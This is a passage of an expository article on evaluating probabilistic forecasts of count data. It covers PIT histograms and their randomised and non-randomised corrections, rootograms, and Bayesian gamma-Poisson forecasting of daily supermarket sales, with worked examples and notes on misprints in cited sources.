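# Checking probabilistic forecasts of count time series with predictive distributions and probability integral transform histograms

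## What a probabilistic forecast of counts is and how it can be checked

A count time series is a sequence of whole numbers, one for each day, week, month or year, such as the units of a product that a shop sells each day, the cases of a disease that clinics report each week, or the accidents in an industry each year. A point forecast gives a single number for the next count. A probabilistic forecast is a predictive distribution, which gives a probability to every possible count (0, 1, 2 and so on), and these probabilities add up to 1. We can check them against later outcomes by seeing, for example, whether events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

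A common tool for checking probabilistic forecasts is the probability integral transform (PIT), which turns a forecast and the outcome that followed it into one number between 0 and 1. Pearson used the transform as early as 1933, and Philip Dawid proposed it as a test of forecasts in 1984. It works directly for quantities on a continuous scale, such as temperature, but for counts it can give misleading results even when the forecasts are perfect.

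### Two distributions for counts

The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution. It has one parameter, the mean μ, and gives the count y the probability e^(−μ) μ^y / y!, where y! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to y (and 0! is 1). Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, also equals μ, so choosing the mean also fixes the spread. Real counts often spread more widely than this. Somaraj, Chougale and colleagues (2026), in *Count data modeling and forecasting of malaria incidence*, fitted Poisson models to the monthly malaria cases of the Mumbai region from 2012 to 2019 and found substantial overdispersion, meaning a variance larger than the mean.

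Overdispersion arises when the underlying rate of events is itself unsteady, a point that *Scalable model selection for count time series with structural breaks* (2026) makes about counts of deaths. Suppose the rate changes from month to month, with mean μ and variance v. In a month with rate λ the count has variance λ, which averages out at μ, and the movement of the rate adds v on top. The total is μ + v. If the rate follows a gamma distribution (a flexible distribution for positive quantities) with shape parameter k, then v = μ²/k and the counts follow the negative binomial distribution, which has mean μ and variance μ + μ²/k. With a mean of 10 and k = 5 the variance is 30, three times the Poisson value. As k grows the extra term vanishes and the Poisson distribution comes back as a limiting case. (Somaraj and colleagues print the extra term as μ/k². That must be a slip, since they go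 on to describe a variance that grows with the square of the mean.)

The difference matters even when the mean is small. Here are the two distributions for a product that sells one unit a day on average:

| Units sold | Poisson, mean 1 | Negative binomial, mean 1, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.031 |
| 5 or more | 0.004 | 0.031 |

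Both distributions have a mean of 1, so the mean alone doesn't distinguish them. A manager who wants to meet all demand on at least 98% of days needs three units on the shelf if the Poisson forecast is right and five if the negative binomial is right. Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting*, argued that this kind of problem is becoming more common. As shops store their data in finer detail, the counts in each series get lower, and methods that treat sales as continuous become inadequate.

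### Calibration and sharpness

The error of a point forecast is the distance between it and the outcome. Somaraj and colleagues measure accuracy this way. They simulate many possible futures, reduce them to one number per month, and compare that number with the observed cases, without using the spread of the simulated futures. A predictive distribution needs another kind of check, because the forecast is a whole distribution and the outcome is one number. A single outcome is also rarely enough to judge the forecast. Five sales on one day would be surprising under the Poisson forecast in the table, but such a day has a chance of about 4 in 1,000, so it ought to happen over a few years.

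*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives the standard account of how to judge probabilistic forecasts. Calibration is the statistical agreement between the forecasts and the outcomes. Sharpness is the concentration of the predictive distributions, and it depends on the forecasts alone. Under this account, the forecaster aims to make the forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

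One of their simulations shows why forecasts need narrow intervals as well as calibration. The outcome was continuous, but the same reasoning applies to counts. In each of 10,000 rounds, a number μ was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome was then drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster saw μ each time and issued the distribution that generated the outcome. The climatological forecaster ignored μ and always issued the long-run distribution, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both were calibrated. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained 90.0% of the outcomes, and the climatological forecaster's contained 90.7%. But the ideal forecaster's intervals had an average width of 3.29, compared with 4.65 for the climatological forecaster's, and anyone who had to act on the forecasts would want the narrower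 ones. Narrowness alone is worth nothing, because a forecaster can make any interval narrower by letting it miss more outcomes.

Gneiting and colleagues conjectured, in deliberately loose terms, that making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration is equivalent to making ideal forecasts. How far this holds depends on how strictly calibration is defined. They showed that forecasts can be calibrated in the sense measured by the PIT and still be sharper than the true distributions, using an example of two such forecasts whose variances add up to less than those of the true distributions.

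The strictest version of calibration is auto-calibration. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026, *Hierarchies of Calibration*) define it as requiring that, among all the occasions with a given forecast, the outcomes follow exactly that forecast. Outcomes are then indistinguishable from random draws from the predictive distributions. They add that this is difficult to check in practice, except where the outcome has only two possible values. A forecaster who updates a model every week, for example, may never issue the same distribution twice. People who evaluate forecasts therefore use weaker conditions, and the most popular one for continuous outcomes is the condition underlying the PIT.

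### The forecast has to come first

All of this assumes that the forecaster did not know the outcome. Suppose a clinic records 1, 0, 2 and 1 cases in four weeks, and then 6 in the fifth. If the forecaster estimates a Poisson mean from the first four weeks, she gets 1, and the chance of a count of 6 or more is about 1 in 1,700. If she uses all five weeks, she gets a mean of 2, and the chance rises to about 1 in 60. The fifth week looks much less surprising the second time because the forecast already uses its count. The effect can be far larger for a more flexible model with more parameters.

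Dawid built a general approach to statistics on avoiding this. He calls it prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential", and Dawid (1984), *Present Position and Potential Developments*, is an early statement of it. His lecture slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* describe a loop in which the forecaster uses the observations so far to forecast the next one, observes it, and repeats. He sums up the rule as "No peeping". If the forecasts come from a model with unknown parameters, the forecaster has to re-estimate them at every step or, in the Bayesian approach, average over the values that are still plausible. A summary of his tutorial *Prequential Analysis* compares the loop with cross-validation, where an analyst leaves out one observation at a time and predicts it from all the others. Both methods keep an observation out of its own forecast, but cross-validation also uses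 later observations to predict earlier ones, which the sequential loop does not.

Dawid also argued that a forecaster should be judged only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that followed, which Dawid and Vovk call the weak prequential principle in *Prequential probability*. The theory behind the forecasts doesn't count, and neither do the forecasts the same person would have made had events gone differently. Many ordinary significance tests break this rule, but it allows the same check to be used for a Bayesian model, a rule of thumb and a weather forecaster with no explicit method.

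### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) satisfies this rule. The forecast's cumulative distribution function (CDF), P(y), is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most y. The PIT value is P evaluated at the outcome that occurred.

For example, a forecaster expects the next customer to arrive after an average of 10 minutes and uses the exponential distribution, a standard model for waiting times, with CDF P(y) = 1 − e^(−y/10). If the customer arrives after 7 minutes, the PIT value is 1 − e^(−0.7) = 0.50, which means the forecast probability of a shorter wait was 50%. A wait of 25 minutes gives a PIT value of 0.92, well into the upper part of the forecast distribution.

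If the forecast is right, and the outcome is continuous, PIT values are uniform, meaning that they are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The proof is short. Let the outcome Y really follow the distribution P, and let U = P(Y) be its PIT value. Choose any u between 0 and 1, and let q be the point where P(q) = u. There is such a point because P climbs from 0 to 1 without jumps. Assume too that P is always rising. (It can have flat stretches, but outcomes fall there with probability zero, so they do no harm.) Then P(Y) is at most u exactly when Y is at most q, and so

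Pr(U ≤ u) = Pr(Y ≤ q) = P(q) = u.

A variable that falls at or below u with probability u, for every u, is uniform.

If waits average 20 minutes but the forecaster keeps predicting an average of 10, a PIT value above 0.9 corresponds to a wait of more than 23 minutes, which happens 32% of the time instead of 10%. The PIT values therefore cluster near 1, and their histogram is higher on the right. Other forecast errors produce different histogram shapes.

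Checking whether PIT values are uniform tests calibration because each value gives the outcome's position on the forecast's own probability scale. The share of values at or below 0.9 is the share of outcomes at or below their forecast's 90% point. The share between 0.05 and 0.95 is the coverage of the central 90% intervals, meaning the proportion of outcomes that fall inside them. If the values are uniform, the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies at every level. Because the scale is the same for every forecast, one histogram can combine forecasts for a quiet week in June and an epidemic week in January.

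Gneiting and colleagues call this property probabilistic calibration. Let P_t be the forecast at time t and G_t the true distribution, which is never observed. For each forecast, G_t gives the true probability of an outcome below the p-quantile of P_t, such as its 90% point. The forecasts are probabilistically calibrated if these true probabilities average p over a long run, for every p between 0 and 1. The averaging is a weakness because forecasts that are too high can offset forecasts that are too low. Uniform PIT values are therefore necessary but not sufficient for forecasts to be ideal. For example, the climatological forecaster's histogram was as flat as the ideal forecaster's, even though he ignored the most useful information available.

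The order of the PIT values also matters. Dawid's slides state that if one-step-ahead forecasts come from the correct model, the PIT values are independent as well as uniform, whatever that model is. A histogram discards the order, and *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that uniformity gives no information about dependence over time. For example, if forecasts ran too high all summer, so that every PIT value fell below 0.5, and too low all winter, so that every value fell above it, the combined histogram could still be flat. The fault would show only in a plot of the values in time order.

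### Why the plain transform fails for counts

The proof needed a point q with P(q) = u for every u between 0 and 1. For counts, most values of u have no such point, because the CDF is flat between whole numbers and jumps at each of them. For the Poisson distribution with mean 1, the first four jumps take the CDF to P(0) = 0.37, P(1) = 0.74, P(2) = 0.92 and P(3) = 0.98. No count therefore has a PIT value of 0.5, and none has a value below 0.37, the value for a count of zero.

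If a forecaster issues this distribution every day for a product whose sales really follow it, about 37% of her PIT values equal 0.37, another 37% equal 0.74, and the remaining 26% lie above 0.9. In a histogram with ten bars, seven are empty. The PIT values average 0.65, whereas a uniform variable would average 0.5, so someone who read the histogram in the ordinary way would wrongly conclude that her forecasts were too low.

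If the forecast mean changes from day to day, the spikes blur but the upward shift remains. P(Y) is the chance that a second, independent draw from the same distribution is no larger than Y. If ties were impossible, this chance would average one half over Y, and ties raise the average by half their probability. Two independent draws from a Poisson distribution with mean 1 agree 31% of the time, so the average is 0.65. With a mean of 100, they agree about 3% of the time and the average is 0.51, a shift few people would notice. The shift is therefore largest for low counts, such as the sales series that Kolassa describes or yearly totals of rare events.

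*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), which documents a package for scoring forecasts, notes that for whole-number outcomes the PIT is not uniform even when the forecasts are ideal. Two methods correct for this, the randomised PIT and the non-randomised PIT histogram. Both use the interval from P(y − 1) to P(y) instead of P(y) alone. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009) introduced the non-randomised histogram in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*.

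## Two hundred simulated counts: building the histogram and reading its shape

Czado and colleagues tested their histogram on simulated counts, because in a simulation the right forecast is the distribution that produced the data. Paul and Meyer's *Non-Randomized Version of the PIT Histogram (for Count Data)* gives code that repeats the exercise with the R package surveillance. The code draws 200 counts from a negative binomial distribution with mean 5, k = 2 and a variance of 17.5. It sets the random seed, so everyone who runs it gets the same counts.

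The code then compares the counts with three forecasts, all with the correct mean of 5. The Poisson forecast has a variance of 5 and is too narrow. The negative binomial forecast with k = 2 is the true distribution. The negative binomial forecast with k = 1 has a variance of 30 and is too wide. The code uses the same three forecasts for all 200 counts and estimates no parameters from the data. The counts are independent draws with no pattern over time, which makes the histogram shapes easiest to learn.

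Both corrections for counts start from the interval between P(y − 1) and P(y), whose length is the probability that the forecast gave to the observed count y. Here are the intervals for three counts:

| Observed count | Poisson, mean 5 | Negative binomial, k = 2 (true) | Negative binomial, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.007 | 0 to 0.082 | 0 to 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.265 | 0.323 to 0.442 | 0.421 to 0.518 |
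| 12 | 0.995 to 0.998 | 0.922 to 0.941 | 0.888 to 0.907 |

A count of 12 lies in the extreme tail of the Poisson forecast but well inside the widest one. The two corrections differ only in how they add a count's interval of cumulative probability to the histogram.

### The randomised PIT

The randomised PIT picks one point in the interval by chance:

1. Compute P(y − 1) and P(y) for the observed count, taking P(−1) as 0.
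2. Draw a number v from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, with a new draw for every observation.
3. Set u = P(y − 1) + v[P(y) − P(y − 1)].
4. Plot an ordinary histogram of the u values.

For a count of 3 under the Poisson forecast, a draw of v = 0.3 gives u = 0.125 + 0.3 × 0.140 = 0.167.

If the forecast is right, these values are exactly uniform. To prove it, choose any u between 0 and 1, and let m be the count whose interval contains it, so that P(m − 1) < u ≤ P(m). Write Y for the outcome and U for its randomised PIT value. If Y is smaller than m, its whole interval lies below u, and U is certainly below u. If Y is larger than m, U is above u. If Y equals m, the random point falls at or below u with probability (u − P(m − 1)) / (P(m) − P(m − 1)). Under the true forecast, Y is smaller than m with probability P(m − 1) and equal to m with probability P(m) − P(m − 1), and so

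Pr(U ≤ u) = P(m − 1) + [P(m) − P(m − 1)] × (u − P(m − 1)) / (P(m) − P(m − 1)) = u.

The random draw fills in the jumps, which gives the same result as the plain transform does for continuous outcomes. The idea of using a random draw is older than the histogram of Czado and colleagues. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, credit it to Frühwirth-Schnatter in 1996. The *graphical evaluation methodology* guide for topmodels, another R package, follows a definition that Dunn and Smyth published the same year.

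Some texts print the formula wrongly, with P(y) as the first term instead of P(y − 1). They include *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (Funk, Camacho and colleagues, 2019), *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* and the package's 2025 help page, *Probability integral transformation for counts*. The misprint puts the random point in an interval of the right length that begins where the correct one ends, so every value is too high by the probability that the forecast gave to the observed count. For a Poisson forecast with mean 1 and an observed count of 1, the values would run from 0.74 to 1.10, although no probability can exceed 1. Averaged over all counts, the excess for this forecast is 0.31, so a perfect forecaster's values would average 0.81 instead of 0.5, and her forecasts would look much too low.

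The package itself computes the values correctly, because its code, *R/metrics-sample.R*, starts from P(y − 1). The misprint therefore affects only readers who program the formula themselves. The 2025 version of the code draws a single v for all observations and repeats this as many times as the user asks. The usual definition, as in *A Bayesian mixture model for Poisson network autoregression*, has a separate draw for each observation. If every observation has the same forecast, a single v gives all counts of three the same value, so one repetition brings back the spikes that the method should remove. The help page's example uses 30 repetitions, which largely smooths them out.

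### The non-randomised histogram

The non-randomised version spreads each observation evenly over its interval:

1. For observation i, with count y, let F_i(u) be 0 for u up to P(y − 1), 1 for u from P(y) upwards, and (u − P(y − 1)) / (P(y) − P(y − 1)) in between.
2. Average these functions over all n observations to get F̄(u).
3. For a histogram with J bars of equal width, make the height of bar j equal to F̄(j/J) − F̄((j − 1)/J).

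F_i is flat outside the interval and rises in a straight line across it. Its increase across a bin is the share of the observation that goes into that bin.

With ten bins, the count of 3 under the Poisson forecast with mean 5 has an interval from 0.125 to 0.265, of length 0.140. The part from 0.125 to 0.2 lies in the second bin and has length 0.075, about 0.54 of the whole. The other 0.46 lies in the third bin. Each of the 200 observations contributes 1/200 of the total, so this one raises the second bar by 0.0027 and the third by 0.0023. A count of 5 has an interval from 0.440 to 0.616, which puts 0.34 of its weight in the fifth bin, 0.57 in the sixth and 0.09 in the seventh. A count of 0 goes entirely into the first bin.

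The proof for the randomised PIT also applies to this histogram. F_i(u) is the probability that a random point in observation i's interval falls at or below u, so the method gives the histogram you would get by drawing infinitely many random points for each observation. Under the true forecast, F_i(u) averages to u over the possible outcomes, so the expected histogram is flat.

Paul and Meyer's R code computes F_i with a standard function for the uniform distribution, and the remaining steps are an average and a subtraction. The code issues a warning if the forecast gave an observed count a probability of zero, because the interval then has no length. A comment in the code reads "Our predictive model is really bad if that happens." But it can also happen with a reasonable model if the user estimates P from a limited number of simulated futures and none of them equals the observed count.

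*Association between respiratory hospital admissions and air quality in Portugal* gives the bar heights correctly but misprints the definition of F_i, setting it to 0 for every u up to P(y) instead of P(y − 1). Taken literally, this definition removes the straight line between P(y − 1) and P(y) and leaves the plain PIT, with its spikes.

### What the three forecasts look like

Because each forecast is the same for all 200 counts, its expected histogram follows directly from the two distributions involved. At the point u = P(m), the average F̄(u) settles at the true probability of a count of m or less, and it runs in straight lines between such points. The long-run bar heights for ten bins are:

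| PIT range | Poisson (too narrow) | True distribution | k = 1 (too wide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 0.287 | 0.100 | 0.049 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 0.076 | 0.100 | 0.084 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 0.061 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 0.055 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.052 | 0.100 | 0.131 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.052 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.055 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.115 |
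| 0.9–1.0 | 0.197 | 0.100 | 0.066 |

The bar heights from any one set of 200 counts vary around these values by chance. Some software plots densities instead, so a flat histogram has bars at 1 rather than 0.1. Paul and Meyer note that, because of an old bug, their function's option for relative frequencies gives densities, and vice versa.

The Poisson forecast produces a U-shaped histogram. It gives counts of 0 or 1 a probability of 4%, but they make up 20% of the outcomes. It gives counts of 9 or more a probability of 7%, but they make up 17%. The intervals for these extra outcomes lie near 0 or 1, which makes the end bars high. In general, when a forecast is too narrow, too many outcomes fall in its tails.

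The forecast with k = 1 produces a hump for the opposite reason. It gives zeros a probability of 17%, but they occur 8% of the time, and it gives counts of 13 or more a probability of 9%, but they occur 6% of the time. The end bars are therefore low and the middle bars are high. The hump is off-centre because the forecast has the right mean but the wrong shape. Its median is 3 and the true median is 4, so slightly more than half of the outcomes fall in its upper half.

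The word "overdispersed" can cause confusion here. The simulated counts are overdispersed, so the Poisson forecast is *under*dispersed, meaning too narrow for them. The U goes with both descriptions. *A hierarchical spatio-temporal model to analyze relative risk variations of COVID-19* (2020) reports the rule of Czado and colleagues in terms of the forecast, with a U meaning an underdispersed predictive distribution and an upside-down U an overdispersed one. Aptech's manual for its statistical software GAUSS wrongly associates humps with intervals that are too narrow and U shapes with intervals that are too wide. The table above shows the error, since the Poisson forecast is too narrow and produces a U.

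### Which way the bars slope

Forecasts that are too low put P(y) close to 1 too often, so the bars rise towards the right. If the forecasts are too high, the bars fall towards the right. Suppose the counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean 5 and the forecaster expects a mean of 4. In the long run, the first bar has a height of 0.045 and the last 0.219. If the two means are swapped, the heights are 0.195 and 0.036.

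Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define the PIT in the usual way but write that an L-shaped histogram, which is high on the left, indicates a downward bias of the forecasts. By their definition, it indicates an upward bias. The slip doesn't affect their results, because they saw no apparent bias in the influenza forecasts they examined. They did see hump-shaped histograms, and for one of their two models hardly any outcomes fell into the lowest or highest tenth of the forecast distribution, so its forecasts were too wide.

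"Skewed to the left" is also ambiguous, so it is better to say where the tall bars are. *Probabilistic forecasting of monthly dengue cases using epidemiological and climate signals* (2026) takes left skew as a sign of systematic overforecasting, which is correct if left skew means that the tall bars are on the left. In the usual statistical sense, though, a left-skewed distribution has its long tail on the left and its tall bars on the right, which would indicate underforecasting.

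The scoringutils package also measures bias for counts, as 1 − [P(y − 1) + P(y)]. The bracket is twice the midpoint of the interval, so the bias is 0 when the midpoint is 0.5, positive when the forecast was too high for the outcome and negative when it was too low. For the count of 3 under the Poisson forecast, it is 1 − 0.39 = 0.61. Under the true forecast it averages 0, because the midpoints average 0.5, although they aren't uniform. The paper on the package prints P(y + 1) where it should have P(y − 1). According to the release notes, a later version corrected the same formula in the help page, and the code was already right.

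### A U shape from forecasts of the right width

Gneiting and colleagues write that U-shaped histograms "often" correspond to predictive distributions that are too narrow, but one of their examples, the mean-biased forecaster, shows another cause. She starts from the true distributions, which the ideal forecaster issued, and keeps the correct variance but adds 1 to the mean or subtracts 1 from it, each with probability one half. When she adds 1, most outcomes fall in the lower part of her forecast, and when she subtracts 1, most fall in the upper part. In the combined ten-bar histogram, the two end bars have a height of 0.20 each, twice what they should be, and the two middle bars have a height of 0.06.

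The same happens with counts. Suppose weekly cases always follow a Poisson distribution with mean 5, and the forecaster issues a Poisson distribution with mean 3 in half of the weeks and mean 7 in the other half. The first bar then has a long-run height of 0.16, the fifth 0.07 and the last 0.21. From this histogram alone, the forecasts look too narrow. The forecaster might widen them, which would make the histogram flatter but leave the means wrong.

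Splitting the weeks by forecast mean shows the opposite biases. The bars rise from 0.02 to 0.41 in the weeks with a mean of 3 and fall from 0.30 to 0.01 in the weeks with a mean of 7. With real data, the forecaster doesn't know in advance which weeks to separate and has to guess, for instance by splitting on season or forecast level. A histogram can also be flat when biases in both directions combine with forecasts that are too wide.

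Errors in the outer tails are also often invisible in a PIT histogram because, as the guide to topmodels points out, each bar covers many observations. In the simulation, about 7 of the 200 counts should be 15 or more. Under the Poisson forecast, such a count has a chance of about 1 in 4,400, but it goes into the same last bar as the nines and tens, which are only unusual under the forecast. The guide recommends a normal quantile plot for the tails. To make one, the analyst converts each randomised PIT value into a point of a standard normal distribution (0.5 becomes 0, 0.999 becomes 3.09) and compares the sorted results with what a normal sample would give. This stretches out the two ends of the scale, so 0.9999 is plotted well away from 0.95.

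### Choosing between the two repairs

The randomised PIT adds noise unrelated to the forecasts. In the simulation, the third bar for the true forecast covers the bin from 0.2 to 0.3, which lies entirely within the interval for a count of 2, from 0.198 to 0.323. About 25 of the 200 counts are twos, and each has an 80% chance of landing in that bin. If the analyst redraws all the random numbers, the number of observations in the bar varies around an average of 20 with a standard deviation of 2, which is tolerable. With 20 observations instead of 200, the average is 2 and the standard deviation about 0.6, so two analysts with the same data and forecasts could easily show histograms that look different. *Graphics for Assessing Goodness of Fit*, which is also documentation for topmodels, recommends drawing more random points per observation for small data sets. As the number of draws grows, the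 result approaches the non-randomised histogram.

The non-randomised histogram adds no randomness to the data, so everyone gets the same picture, but it looks smoother than the data justify. For example, if a product's daily sales are Poisson with mean 1 and the forecast is that same distribution every day, the method spreads each day without sales evenly over the interval from 0 to 0.37. In a ten-bar histogram, only these days contribute to the first three bars, so those bars always have the same height. The fifth, sixth and seventh bars are also equal, because they come entirely from days with one sale. These level stretches only reflect how the method spreads each count, but a reader may take them as evidence of good calibration. Gneiting and colleagues found 10 or 20 bins generally adequate for continuous outcomes, but for counts this low, ten bars already show more detail than the data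 contain.

Because of the smoothing, the bars also vary less by chance than they would for a genuine sample of uniform values, so a test designed for such a sample doesn't suit them. The non-randomised histogram doesn't give a single value for each observation, so an analyst who wants to plot the values in time order, or to check whether they are independent, has to use the randomised PIT. The result of a formal test on the randomised values changes with the random draw, and *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* advises against such tests in most applied work, because forecast errors are often correlated and the tests penalise even slight departures from perfect calibration.

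Most software now uses the non-randomised version of the histogram. It is the default in topmodels, according to *PIT Histograms for Assessing Goodness of Fit of Probability Models*, and the developers of scoringutils made it the default for counts when they rewrote the package. It is also common in applied work. *Changing contribution of a shared neighbourhood pattern to reported sexual and non-sexual* (2026) uses it for yearly counts of reported violence against women and girls in the neighbourhoods of Medellín, Colombia. The predictions there come from leaving out one observation at a time, so they are not strictly forecasts, but the histogram works the same way.

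As a second check, the Medellín researchers withheld 428 of their 2,850 counts at random, refitted the model to the rest, and measured how many of the withheld counts fell inside their 95% prediction intervals. Coverage at one level is a coarser summary than a histogram, but readers can understand it without knowing what a PIT value is.

### Comparing the frequency of each count

A PIT histogram doesn't show which counts cause its shape. A tall first bar for the Poisson forecast could come from too many zeros, too many ones or both. A more direct check is to compare each count's observed frequency with its expected frequency under the forecasts.

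Gneiting and colleagues call agreement between the two *marginal calibration*. To check it, the analyst averages the forecast CDFs over all occasions, subtracts the share of outcomes at or below each value, and plots the difference. For good forecasts the curve stays close to zero. For the Poisson forecast in the simulation, the long-run curve starts slightly below zero, falls to −0.20 at a count of 2 and then climbs to +0.10 at a count of 8, so the forecast gives too little probability to counts of 2 or less and to counts above 8. For the forecast with k = 1, the curve rises to +0.11 at a count of 1 and is slightly below zero from 7 onwards. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, this diagram revealed faults in two forecasters whose PIT histograms were flat. Czado and colleagues adapted the diagram to counts and applied it, along with other tools, to patent data and to larynx cancer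 cases in Germany.

The rootogram shows the same comparison as bars, one for each possible count. It goes back to John Tukey, and Kleiber and Zeileis developed it further in 2016. For each count j, the observed frequency is the number of times j occurred, and the expected frequency is the sum of the probabilities that the forecasts gave to j. If the forecast is Poisson with mean 1 in one week and mean 5 in the next, the expected number of zeros in the two weeks is 0.368 + 0.007 = 0.375. In the usual "hanging" form, a curve marks the square roots of the expected frequencies, and a bar hangs from the curve at each count, with a length equal to the square root of the observed frequency. The bar ends at zero if the observed and expected frequencies are equal, below zero if the count occurred more often than forecast, and above zero if it occurred less often.

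For the Poisson forecast in the simulation, the expected number of zeros among 200 counts is 1.35. Suppose 16 occur, about as many as the true distribution produces. The bar for zero then starts at √1.35 = 1.16, has length √16 = 4 and ends at −2.84. For a count of 5, the expected number is 35 and about 18 occur, so the bar starts at 5.92, has length 4.24 and ends at 1.68. The bars for high counts also end below zero, and the plot looks like a wave.

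The plot uses square roots because the frequencies of common counts vary more by chance. The raw gaps of 15 for zeros and 17 for fives make the two errors look about equally serious. On the square-root scale, chance moves most bars by roughly half a unit, whether the count is common or fairly rare, and the error for zeros correctly looks much larger. The half-unit rule fails for counts with an expected frequency close to zero.

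*Graphics for Assessing Goodness of Fit* argues that deviations are easier to see in a rootogram than in the diagrams of Gneiting and Czado and their colleagues, which connect the frequencies with lines. This seems right for low counts, because a reader can see at once that the misfit is in the zeros. The Medellín researchers made a similar comparison by simulating 500 data sets from their fitted model and comparing the distribution of counts in these with the observed distribution.

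None of these comparisons checks whether each forecast was issued for the right occasion. Suppose a shop's sales have a mean of 2 on even days and 8 on odd days, and the forecaster swaps the two Poisson distributions. Over the whole period the expected frequencies are exactly right, so the rootogram shows no problem. The error is obvious in the PIT histogram, where more than nine in ten values fall in the first or last bar.

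## Daily supermarket sales: building a Bayesian predictive distribution

In the simulation, all three forecasts were given in advance, and one was the true distribution. A shop has to estimate tomorrow's distribution from past sales, which never determine it exactly. A Bayesian forecaster describes her uncertainty about the parameters with a probability distribution, called the prior before an observation and the posterior after it. To forecast the next count, she averages the count distributions for all parameter values, weighted by the posterior. This average is the posterior predictive distribution.

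Berry and West (2018), in *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series*, built such forecasts for a large US supermarket chain. Their data are the daily unit sales of 179 pasta products in one store over 2,192 days from 1 July 2009. The chain needs a new forecast every day for each of the next 14 days, and it sells thousands of products, so the calculations have to be fast. Much of the study follows two spaghetti products, which Berry and West call items A and B:

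| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean daily sales | 0.9 | 9.6 |
| Variance of daily sales | 1.8 | 30.2 |
| Days without a sale | 52.3% | 1.6% |
| Days without a sale, Poisson with the same mean | 40.7% | 0.007% |

Sales of both products are overdispersed, with more days without sales than expected under a Poisson distribution. Some of the spread comes from things a forecaster can know in advance, such as the price and the day of the week. The rest has to appear as uncertainty in the forecast.

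### From an uncertain rate to a distribution of counts

The simplest case is a product whose daily sales follow a Poisson distribution with a fixed but unknown rate λ. Suppose a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, written Gamma(a, b), describes the forecaster's uncertainty about λ. Its density is b^a λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) / Γ(a), where the gamma function Γ extends the factorial to non-whole numbers and Γ(a) = (a − 1)! for whole a. Its mean is a/b and its variance is a/b².

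If λ were known, the count y would have probability e^(−λ) λ^y / y!. To allow for the uncertainty, she multiplies this by the density of λ and integrates over all positive values:

Pr(Y = y) = ∫ [e^(−λ) λ^y / y!] × [b^a λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) / Γ(a)] dλ = b^a / (Γ(a) y!) × ∫ λ^(a+y−1) e^(−(b+1)λ) dλ.

The last integral contains a gamma density with parameters a + y and b + 1, without its constant. Every density integrates to 1, so the integral must equal Γ(a + y) / (b + 1)^(a+y), and

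Pr(Y = y) = Γ(a + y) / (Γ(a) y!) × (b / (b + 1))^a × (1 / (b + 1))^y.

This is the negative binomial distribution with k = a, mean a/b and variance a/b + a/b². It arose earlier because the rate changed from month to month, but here the rate may be constant, and the extra term a/b² comes only from the forecaster's uncertainty about it.

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior density is proportional to the same product, the prior density times the probability of the observed count. This product contains the factor λ^(a+y−1) e^(−(b+1)λ), so the posterior is Gamma(a + y, b + 1). *Sequential Bayesian Analysis of Multivariate Count Data* (Aktekin, Polson and Soyer, 2016) combines both results in one identity, in which the prior times the likelihood equals the posterior times the forecast.

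The update adds the new sales to a and one day to b. Suppose the forecaster starts with Gamma(10, 2), which carries as much information as 10 sales in 2 days. Her forecast has mean 5 and variance 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. If the shop then sells 3 units, the posterior is Gamma(13, 3), and the next forecast has mean 13/3 ≈ 4.33 and variance 13/3 + 13/9 ≈ 5.78. The new mean lies between the old mean of 5 and the observed 3, but closer to 5 because the prior counts as two days and the observation as one.

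A plug-in forecast would take the estimate of 4.33 as if it were exact and issue a Poisson distribution with mean and variance 4.33. The means agree, but the probabilities differ:

| Units sold | Plug-in Poisson | Posterior predictive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.193 | 0.169 |
| 10 or more | 0.014 | 0.030 |

To meet all demand on at least 98% of days, a manager would stock nine units under the plug-in forecast and ten under the Bayesian forecast. The difference is small and shrinks as data accumulate. After 100 days and 433 sales, uncertainty about the rate adds only 0.04 to a variance of 4.33.

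Uncertainty about λ matters much more for totals than for single days. Suppose the forecaster with Gamma(13, 3) wants to predict total sales over the next 14 days, which have a mean of 60.7. The plug-in forecast gives this total a variance of 60.7 and a standard deviation of 7.8. But if λ is higher than she thinks, it is higher on all 14 days, so uncertainty about λ adds 14² × 13/9 = 283 to the variance. The correct standard deviation is 18.5. The plug-in forecast is tolerable for one day, but its standard deviation for the 14-day total is less than half the correct value.

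### Letting the rate drift

If the rate is assumed fixed, b grows by one every day, and after six years a new observation would hardly change the forecast. But demand changes, so forecasters discount old evidence by multiplying both parameters by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 before each forecast. With δ = 0.9, Gamma(13, 3) becomes Gamma(11.7, 2.7). The mean stays at 4.33, but the variance of the rate rises from 1.44 to 1.60. If the shop then sells y units, the posterior is Gamma(11.7 + y, 3.7).

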